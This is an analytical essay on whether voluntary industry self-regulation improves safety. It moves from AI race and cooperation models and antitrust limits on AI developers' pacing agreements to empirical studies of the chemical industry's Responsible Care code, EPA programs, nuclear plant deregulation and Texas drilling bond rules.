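Suppose a supplier sells $100 million of goods a year. Its fixed costs are $60 million and its other costs are 35 cents per dollar of sales, so it makes $5 million. A customer that buys a tenth of its output demands a safety standard that would cost the supplier $2 million a year. If the supplier refuses and loses the account, it gives up $10 million of sales but saves only $3.5 million of costs, which turns its profit into a $1.5 million loss, so it will meet the standard. If its fixed costs were only $5 million and its other costs were 90 cents per dollar of sales, it would still make $5 million, but losing the account would reduce its profit by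 only $1 million, so it would refuse. Thin margins also matter, because a supplier with a $30 million profit could lose the account and stay in business while it waited for the customer to give in.

This explains why suppliers follow a standard, but not why their big customers demand one. Maurer thinks private standards work best where the customers are a few large companies selling to the public, such as supermarket chains. These companies often compete on quality or social responsibility instead of price. Because their prices are similar, shoppers can easily switch over a scandal about fishing methods or coffee workers' wages, so executives are sensitive to what shoppers think. He adds that a successful standard should avoid raising prices for shoppers. Big customers often share the power to write the standard with their suppliers, who tend to know more about designing one. They may also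 share it with well-known advocacy groups, whose involvement shows the public that the standard is more than a publicity stunt. The groups can then threaten to leave if the standard becomes too weak.

The argument depends most on customers noticing and caring about the harm. Frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, have high fixed costs because training a model is expensive, while serving one more customer is comparatively cheap. A bank that buys an AI model may therefore have some power to demand that the model not leak its data. It has much less reason to ask about harm the model could do to third parties.

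### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

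Suppose *n* teams are competing and none knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (*n*) or their hostility (*e*) increases, and rises as ability matters more relative to cutting safety (a higher μ).

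Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the possible difference in ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution:

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

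Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is generally more dangerous when teams know more about each other's ability. When every team knows every other team's ability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. A team that knows no one's ability can't tell when the race is close, so it can't cut safety in response. But when ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

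Every team in this model loses everything it values in a disaster, whichever team causes it. The teams therefore have no external harm to ignore, yet they still race. But the model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, all of which could reward safety. Its weakest assumption is probably that one team eventually wins for good. If that never happens in AI development, a team loses much less by being second this year, and teams have time to punish each other for cutting corners.

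In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assume only that being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage, not that the race has a finish line. In their model, two companies each choose whether to develop their systems responsibly. A company is more likely to be responsible if it trusts the other to be, if both gain a lot when both are responsible, if it loses little by being responsible alone, if it gains little by being irresponsible alone, and if both suffer when neither is responsible.

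Trust alone does not always keep companies responsible. Suppose each company earns 10 if both are responsible and 6 if neither is, while a company that cheats alone earns 14 and leaves the responsible one with 2. Each company then earns 4 more by cheating, whatever the other does, so in a game played once it has reason to cheat even if it trusts the other completely. If liability or lost customers reduced the reward for cheating alone from 14 to 9, a company would be responsible if it thought the other at least 80 percent likely to be. If a company that was responsible alone also earned 5 instead of 2, that threshold would fall to 50 percent.

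Askell and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and the market already make them pay for more of the harm their products do. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. But if AI progress is very fast, AI companies may face something closer to a one-shot game, which corresponds to a low δ in the repeated-game formula.

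They acknowledge that their analysis is simplified. Companies can be responsible to different degrees, and one may neglect safety without realizing it. It may also be unclear whether a company has kept to an agreement. This is perhaps the most serious difficulty, since rivals can't retaliate against cheating they can't recognize. They also assume that being ahead is an advantage, which is uncertain. They cite research arguing that late entrants to a market often do better because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes.

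The problem can also be modeled as a trade-off between safety and performance. Suppose a precaution makes an AI model 2 percent less useful. If customers rarely compare models, the developer might lose 2 percent of its sales. If a rival sells a nearly identical model without the precaution, the developer might lose 10 percent. The rival then makes the safety tax, which is what the developer gives up to make its model safer, five times as large. If both developers adopted the precaution, neither would lose customers to the other. A common standard can therefore make a precaution cheaper for everyone who adopts it, but it also increases the reward for secretly dropping the precaution.

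Competition makes firms less careful in only some of the economic models that Trout reviews. In the simplest models, firms that are liable for the harm they do to third parties take proper care however many rivals they have. Competition reduces care when safety research is an upfront cost and rivals can copy the results, or when firms expect a better return from other investments. Suppose a $50 million research project would save $1 in accident costs per customer. A single developer with 100 million customers would fund it. Five developers with 20 million customers each would save only $20 million apiece, so none would fund it alone, even if it could keep the results secret. They could fund it jointly, as American car insurers have done with an institute that develops safer designs and rates cars for crashworthiness.

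Trout finds the evidence from other industries thin. One study found that firms in industries with fewer rivals invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. The trade-off model is also weakest where safety and performance go together. An AI model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so competition should increase spending on reliability.

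### Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

Several of the remedies these models suggest require rivals to coordinate, and antitrust law limits what they may agree to. Lenox writes that an industry body can't organize a boycott of firms that ignore its standard or raise those firms' costs, and that even fining its own members may worry the authorities. Members have to accept any punishment voluntarily and can escape it by leaving.

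Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of common standards, because rivals can use one to agree not to do better than it requires. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to reduce them more than the law required.

Agreements to slow AI development are the most exposed to antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a joint promise to develop AI more slowly as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid. An existing statute that shelters joint research offers only partial protection. Because of this risk, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for an antitrust waiver when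 he called for a slower pace in September 2026, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. These are only allegations, but the lawsuit shows that even talking about restraint carries some legal risk.

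Lawyers disagree about how large the antitrust risk is. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies' own statements had put them in a difficult position, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks they would have been safer agreeing on common safety procedures and letting any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that the law already protects such agreements.

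American officials have mostly resisted an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. That would cover a warning about a newly discovered weakness, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to release a model.

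Developers thus have the clearest legal permission to share information that helps each protect its own systems. Permission is least clear for agreements on pace, where the repeated-game model predicts the strongest temptation to cheat and so the greatest need for enforcement. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection.

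A government could let the members of a safety program punish outsiders. Lenox mentions a proposal for chemical companies to charge non-members more for supplies, which would hurt non-members because chemical firms buy so much from each other. But firms that may lawfully coordinate those prices may find it easier to fix other prices too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. A legislature could instead deal with free-riders directly by making the standard compulsory, but that would no longer be self-regulation. Lenox also notes that leading firms sometimes want a compulsory standard because it keeps out new competitors.

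## Statistical comparisons of members and non-members of voluntary programs

The economic models predict that firms will neglect a voluntary standard when nobody checks or punishes them. Economists have tested this by comparing firms that joined a voluntary program with firms that didn't. They have often studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, partly because larger chemical plants have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to the program.

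### Self-selection

Because of self-selection, raw figures for members and non-members can mislead. For example, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 1.59 serious accidents a year per 100 plants among Responsible Care members and 1.12 among non-members. But members' plants are larger. In a similar set of plants covered by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, members' plants averaged 264 employees and non-members' plants averaged 102. Using those averages, members had only a little more than half as many accidents per employee as non-members, but neither comparison shows the program's effect.

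The gap between members and non-members is the program's effect on members plus the gap that would have existed without the program. Suppose the plants that join would have cut pollution by 3 percent a year on their own, and the others by 6 percent. If the program adds one percentage point, members cut 4 percent, and a simple comparison suggests that joining slowed their progress. If the rates were reversed, a program with no effect would appear to work.

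Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a plant's size and products, or match each member with a non-member that seemed equally likely to join. Neither method accounts for differences they can't measure, such as how much the chief executive worries about accidents. A fixed-effects model removes any difference that stays constant, because it compares each firm with itself before and after it joined. But its estimate of the program's effect comes only from firms that joined or left during the study, which may be few.

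Another method uses an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection to the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The pressure makes it cheaper for Dow to join Responsible Care, since it has to cut pollution there anyway, but it shouldn't directly affect pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Suppose such pressure makes firms 20 percentage points more likely to join, and their other plants pollute 1 percent less. If the pressure affects those other plants only by getting firms to join, joining must have cut pollution by 5 percent. The method fails if the pressure also affects them in another way, for instance if Dow's engineers use what they learn in New Jersey at the Louisiana plant.

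### The chemical industry's code

After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, the American public came to distrust chemical companies as a group. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, therefore made the Responsible Care code a condition of membership, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

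The code has ten guiding principles and, in its original form, six sets of management practices covering pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, emergency planning, transport, and what happens to products after sale. There are more than 100 practices, but they specify actions rather than results. The pollution practices, for example, include "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but don't specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices.

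Companies graded their own progress, and a member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organization, asked 192 member facilities nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group asked again in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share what the program required. By then the association had introduced reviews by industry peers, but these weren't audits and didn't look for violations of the law.

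### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. After these adjustments, members still polluted more than non-members when the program began. Members also tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry and to be better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies they recognized.

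After joining, members reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects model. That model's estimate was based only on firms that joined late or left early, and membership in the sample grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the program made members worse. They are more confident that it didn't make them better, because none of their estimates are in that direction.

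The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. But the acceleration came from firms outside Responsible Care, so the industry-wide trend alone is not evidence that the program worked. Members improved no faster after 1990 than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward non-members. If so, it helped reduce their releases, and a comparison of the two groups would count that benefit against it. Non-members might also have been responding to tighter air-pollution rules, or have reported their releases less carefully.

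Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for self-selection more directly, using data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. For firms with several plants, their instruments included the characteristics of the firm's other plants, as in the Dow example. For all firms, they also used whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. Such a firm had presumably joined for the lobbying and publicity, and came under the code because it was already a member.

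In a simple comparison, members' pollution intensity (toxic air pollution per employee) was roughly 20 percent higher than non-members', other things being equal. Most of this apparent harm came from self-selection, because firms that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join. Correcting for this lowered the estimate for all plants to about 5 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. The program's true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Even a 2 percent reduction would be small compared with the average plant's 6 percent annual decline in pollution intensity.

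Some of their other estimates suggest that members polluted more because they joined. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger allowed the effect to vary over time, they found increases of 7 to 9 percent in some periods, significant only at the loosest customary threshold. In the version they published in 2013, with 3,278 plants, joining raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The size of the increase evidently depends a good deal on the sample and the method, so it would be unwise to rely on any one figure, but the estimates are much more consistent in showing no reduction.

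Two possible reasons for an increase in members' pollution are that regulators watched members less closely or that firms treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Cleaner plants showed the larger increases, while the dirtiest may have learned something from other members. In theory, some members could reduce pollution while others free-ride, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a statistically significant reduction in only about 1 percent of yearly observations of members' plants.

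### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. They combined their pollution records with the reports that employers must file with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when an accident kills a worker or puts three in the hospital. There were only 304 such accidents in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year).

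Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants as their instrumental variable. The law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so joining a program that also involved cuts added less of a burden for firms with a high share. They argue that the share shouldn't affect accidents directly, because burning off a toxic gas before it leaves the chimney is a different job from putting a guard on a machine. That is reasonable, though a firm that rebuilds its equipment to meet an air-pollution rule may also make it safer. Li and colleagues later used the same instrument but expected a high share to make firms less likely to join, because heavily regulated firms would be reluctant to take on further costs.

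The model estimates how many accidents members' plants would have had each year with and without the program:

| Accidents per 100 members' plants | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or the code's own subjects | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The first row shows a 69 percent reduction, or about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. Members still had more accidents per plant than non-members, so the result depends on an estimate that they would have had far more without the program. That estimate is high because, after adjustment for self-selection, the firms that joined appear to have been unusually prone to accidents.

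These numbers can't all be right. Every accident in the second row is also a reported accident, so the second row can't be larger than the first, but it is in the estimates without the program. The estimates are very imprecise because there were so few accidents. The reductions in the first two rows are statistically significant only at the loosest customary threshold, and the reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant even at that threshold.

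Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program and found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. By this estimate, members would have had about 2.25 accidents per 100 plants without the program instead of 1.59, so it prevented roughly 30 percent of them. Matching can't correct for differences the data don't show, so it would understate the benefit if the firms that joined were more dangerous in those ways. It is therefore more believable that the program reduced accidents than that it reduced them by a particular amount.

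Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the program saved between $180 million and $800 million a year. They multiply the number of accidents avoided at 1,037 plants (about 7 on the lower estimate and 31 on the higher) by $26 million of property damage per accident. This is between $170,000 and $780,000 per plant, a large private return for a program that mainly requires managers' attention. But the true savings are probably smaller. The $26 million comes from studies of accidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries, while the reports to OSHA also include falls, which can kill a worker without damaging the plant.

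### Whether self-interest explains the difference

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the different results by arguing that safety is profitable for the firm while cutting pollution often isn't, and that the program made executives notice savings they had overlooked. The accident study, if correct, supports the idea that firms can have a financial reason to improve safety and still overlook it.

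Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of the program on accidents. Preventing accidents was presumably still profitable, so on the simplest version of the theory the effect should have continued. They suggest that the program helped only its early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up. OSHA had also introduced a process-safety rule in 1992 that applied to members and non-members alike. If safety is profitable, we would expect other firms to catch up, since they have reason to copy a profitable practice once they learn of it. But then the theory is consistent with both an advantage for members and the lack of one, so neither result is a very strong test of it.

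There are other possible explanations for the different results on accidents and pollution. Responsible Care was a response to an accident, so plant managers may have put the safety codes first, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge. The safety requirements may also have been clearer. A plant can tell whether it has carried out a safety audit, but a requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste is hard to fail. Unlike the self-interest theory, these explanations imply that a stricter pollution code might have worked even though it cost members money.

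The data differ too. Plants report some pollution every year, so researchers can detect small changes, but serious accidents are so rare that only a large effect would show up. The two results are closer than "worked" and "didn't work" suggest, because the accident study can't rule out that the program had no effect, and the pollution study can't quite rule out a small reduction.

Accidents reported to OSHA mostly measure harm to the firm's own workers. They wouldn't include a gas cloud that sickened neighbors but put no worker in the hospital. *Irresponsible Care*, a critical report by the campaign group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, instead used the national record of oil and chemical discharges from 1990 through 2003. Discharges are closer to what worries the public about chemical plants, but counting them has the same self-selection problem unless the plants compared are similar. Even a large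 fall in workplace accidents wouldn't show that the program had made another Bhopal less likely, because disasters of that size are too rare to appear in the data.

### Outside certification

In June 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. Certification became mandatory in 2005, members had until the end of 2007 to obtain it, and they had to renew it every three years. Li and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period. If accidents fell by 30 percent at members' plants and 20 percent at other plants, the researchers would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to certification, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

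Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents in the first version of their study. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, uses a smaller set of 1,136 facilities and reaches the same conclusion. They suggest that safety was already in every plant's interest, so auditors had little to add. That may be right, but the first version included only 150 accidents over 16 years, about 55 at members' plants. If certification had prevented a quarter of members' accidents, it would have prevented less than one a year, which would be very hard to detect.

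Certification may have done more to reduce pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members and non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li and colleagues report that an earlier version of this study found that pollution fell more at members' plants after certification. They conclude that outside auditors help when a program isn't working, as with pollution, but not when it already works, as with safety.

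This fits the idea that firms most need checking when a measure isn't profitable. But the association had also adopted a new management system in 2003, so the auditors may not be the only cause. Li and colleagues write that the association refused to give them membership records despite repeated calls and emails, so the researchers had to assume that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout.

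### Share prices after other firms' accidents

Responsible Care may have protected the industry's reputation even if it did little about pollution. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how one chemical firm's accident affected the value of other firms. This spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the program began. A chemical company therefore had something to gain from the program's existence, because its shareholders lost less when a rival had an accident.

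Investors may have thought members had become safer, which would agree with the study of accidents. Or they may have expected the program to prevent new laws or calm the public, in which case shares could recover without any plant becoming safer. Memories of Bhopal were also fading. King and Lenox had already warned that a trade association, unlike a fishermen's union, can protect its members by changing what people think. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish even if their reputation is good, but a chemical industry can keep polluting as long as outsiders believe it is improving.

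### Promises to self-police under the Clean Air Act

A regulator can make firms more likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they would look for their own violations and report them in return for lighter penalties.

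Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were also less likely to follow through.

The repeated-game model can explain why surveillance helped and threats didn't. Surveillance raises the chance of catching a firm that breaks its promise, and it continues after the promise is made. A threat may end once the firm promises, so a firm that wants only to be left alone has a reason to promise and then do nothing. Short and Toffel emphasize motives, and think coercion can undermine a firm's sense that it ought to comply. Self-selection could also produce the pattern, because regulators are more likely to threaten the firms they trust least. Whichever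 explanation is right, the firms made these promises under a law that inspectors already enforced, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

### The 33/50 program and the problem of additionality

Governments also run voluntary programs. The EPA's 33/50 program, launched in 1991, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) distinguish such programs from Responsible Care, where a disaster had given firms a strong reason to improve their image. They think almost all federal and state voluntary programs in the United States offer firms neither an explicit reward nor an explicit threat.

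The 33/50 program began in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so earlier reductions counted toward its goal. Suppose releases had been falling by 6 percent a year anyway, as pollution intensity did at the average chemical plant in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data. By 1995 they would have been 35 percent below their 1988 level without any program. A company could then report that it was most of the way to the 50 percent target even though the program had changed nothing, a problem known as additionality.

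Researchers who tried to separate the program's effect from the trend have reached different conclusions. In a literature review, Li and colleagues list four studies that found the program reduced pollution and three that found no such benefit. The earliest of the four, by Khanna and Damon in 1999, found that participants cut their toxic releases more than non-participants did, but by less than the program's overall goal. Among the three that found no benefit, Gamper-Rabindran weighted the chemicals by their danger to health and found no reduction relative to non-participants in several key industries. Vidovic and Khanna could attribute only a very small percentage of the fall in participants' emissions to the program.

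The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A company can reduce the total weight of its releases without reducing the danger if it cuts the heavier but less toxic chemicals first, so a program can succeed when releases are measured by weight but not when they are measured by toxicity. The results also depend on which companies the researchers studied and how they corrected for self-selection.

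The review finds similarly mixed results for other programs. Ski resorts that joined the Sustainable Slopes Program had no better environmental performance than resorts that stayed out. Several studies found improvements at plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires an independent audit. But the audit does not guarantee better performance. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study in which certified pulp and paper mills in Quebec polluted more than comparable uncertified mills.

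Comparing members with non-members can also understate what a program achieves. If companies join to prevent a new law, their competitors outside the program face the same threat and may cut pollution for the same reason. Non-members may also copy cleaner methods that members develop. Some of the programs found to have small effects may therefore have improved their whole industry. Measuring that improvement would require knowing how the industry would have behaved without the program, and researchers can't learn this from non-members if the program changed them too.

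## Natural experiments in which a firm's own stake in safety changed

Natural experiments reduce the problem of self-selection because firms don't choose when an outside event, such as a new law, changes their stake in safety. If firms whose stake grew then improve their safety more than similar unaffected firms, the larger stake is the likely reason. This holds only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way and the event changed nothing else that affects safety. The second condition is hard to meet because a law that changes one incentive often changes several.

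These studies test the idea behind aligned measures, that firms take more care when they profit more from it. They don't test whether a code of conduct works.

### Nuclear reactors that lose money when they stop

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from utilities to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners had to sell at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

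Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the safety records of the two groups before and after the sales. She used the reactors that stayed with utilities to account for nationwide changes in safety, and adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology. According to her summary, all four of her measures fell at the reactors that changed hands: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but she got similar results with several versions of the model.

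The reactors also ran more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found a 10-percentage-point gain in operating efficiency, as reported in NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011). A reactor running at 80 percent of its maximum output, for example, would rise to 90 percent. The gain added more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the rise in output with more years of data. More running time gives a plant more chances to have an accident, so even a constant number of malfunctions would have been an improvement. In the 80-to-90 example, it would mean 11 percent fewer malfunctions per unit of electricity.

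Hausman thinks the new owners improved management and maintenance, which helped both output and safety, because a reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so an independent owner loses a large profit whenever it stops. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour and saves $10 of that in fuel when shut down. Each day of shutdown then costs the owner $960,000, and a 30-day shutdown costs about $29 million before repairs. If a $6 million overhaul lowers the yearly chance of such a shutdown by ten percentage points, it saves the owner $2.9 million a year and pays for itself in just over two years. A utility that could charge its customers for both the overhaul and the lost output would have had much less reason to prevent shutdowns.

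Besides changing the owners' incentives, the sales brought more reactors under the same companies, which may have been better at running them. Davis and Wolfram found that this consolidation explained very little of the increase in output, but it could have mattered more for safety.

The evidence that safety improved is also weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns and found it much smaller and less significant after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. It became insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

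Data from before 2008 might miss some of the benefit if better maintenance takes years to show results, but an effect that disappears without two particular years could also be due to luck. Lei and Tsai's criticism concerns emergency shutdowns, so it doesn't directly challenge the results for fires, enforcement actions or radiation. It also doesn't show that safety got worse, as opponents of the sales had predicted. It is therefore safer to conclude that the profit motive didn't harm everyday safety at these plants than to conclude that it improved it.

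Even this conclusion may not apply to the worst accidents. Hausman notes that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that her measures are only presumed to track it. An owner loses money within the month when a broken pump stops the reactor, but may lose nothing for forty years because of a weak flood wall, and the law limits what the owner has to pay if the wall fails. Hausman therefore considers the owners' incentives inadequate and strict regulation clearly necessary.

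Her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep running a reactor with a defect that endangered the public but didn't interrupt production. The threat of a shutdown gives the owner a financial reason to fix it. The industry's own inspection body also inspected American reactors, but its members could not ignore the government regulator.

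Hausman also warns that the results may not hold for a plant that is about to close. In the example, the owner needs just over two years to recover the cost of the overhaul, so an owner who planned to close the reactor next year would skip it.

### Texas drillers who had to carry insurance

A firm's stake in safety can also change when it can no longer escape its debts through bankruptcy. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas law that required oil and gas drillers to have a bond or insurance for environmental damage they might not be able to pay for. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based each driller's premium on its finances and safety record. A careless driller with little money therefore had to pay in advance for some of the harm it might do.

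Many drillers were extremely small. The smallest fifth of Texas operators each took in less than $27,000 a year in 2010 dollars, according to the online appendix to Boomhower's paper. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of sealing an old well at $20,000 to $180,000. An unsealed well can pollute groundwater and leak methane. An operator whose last well ran dry could easily owe more than a year's income for sealing it. Such operators were judgment-proof, meaning they had too little money to pay what they could owe. If one went bankrupt, the well became an orphan that somebody else had to seal.

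The law passed in June 2001 but took effect for each firm when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't pick a later one. In September 2002, for example, Boomhower could compare firms that already had a bond with similar firms that didn't need one until winter, while both faced the same oil price. Output at the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent when the requirement took effect for them. In other years, renewing a license had no measurable effect on output.

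Many of the smallest firms left the industry. The following figures cover firms that were producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm, by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
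| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The requirement made almost no difference to the largest firms, which could already pay for the damage they might do. The American Economic Association reports that drillers with the worst environmental records were among those that left.

Boomhower found that most of the departing firms' production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. About 13 percent of the best leases held by the smaller three-fifths of firms changed hands in the year of the bond requirement, compared with about 4 percent in a normal year. Boomhower also found that the production that stopped was expensive and may have done more harm than good. Shavell's theory predicts this pattern for judgment-proof firms.

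The environmental record improved on every measure Boomhower used. Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the requirement and about 3 afterward. The number of orphan wells fell by 65 percent relative to the number of leases these firms had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 percent per lease. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

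The evidence on orphan wells is the strongest, because their number fell sharply when the requirement took full effect, mostly among small firms. Violations fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones, which makes it less likely that inspectors had become more lenient toward everyone.

The cause of the fall in blowouts is less certain. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared statewide totals before and after the law. When he used neighboring Louisiana to account for changes in the wider industry, the estimated reduction shrank from 69 to 51 percent, which is still large. Texas changed several other rules in 2001 and 2002, but these were mostly procedural and seem unlikely to explain the fall.

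Blowouts and violations began to fall in June 2001, before any firm needed a bond. Firms may have started improving their records early to get cheaper insurance, but such an early effect is harder to establish than one that begins when each firm renews its license.

The law worked partly by changing which firms drilled. A careless firm could become careful or leave, and many left. Such departures improve an industry's record even if no remaining firm drills more safely. They would be a serious drawback where small firms are safe but can't afford a bond, though the Texas results suggest that many of the firms that left weren't safe.

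Firms can also avoid cleanup costs by selling their wells before the costs come due. Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. NBER reports that five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than one that hadn't been sold. The gap was largest for wells sold to small firms. Wells that large firms sold to small ones were roughly 9 percentage points less likely to be sealed than wells that large firms kept.

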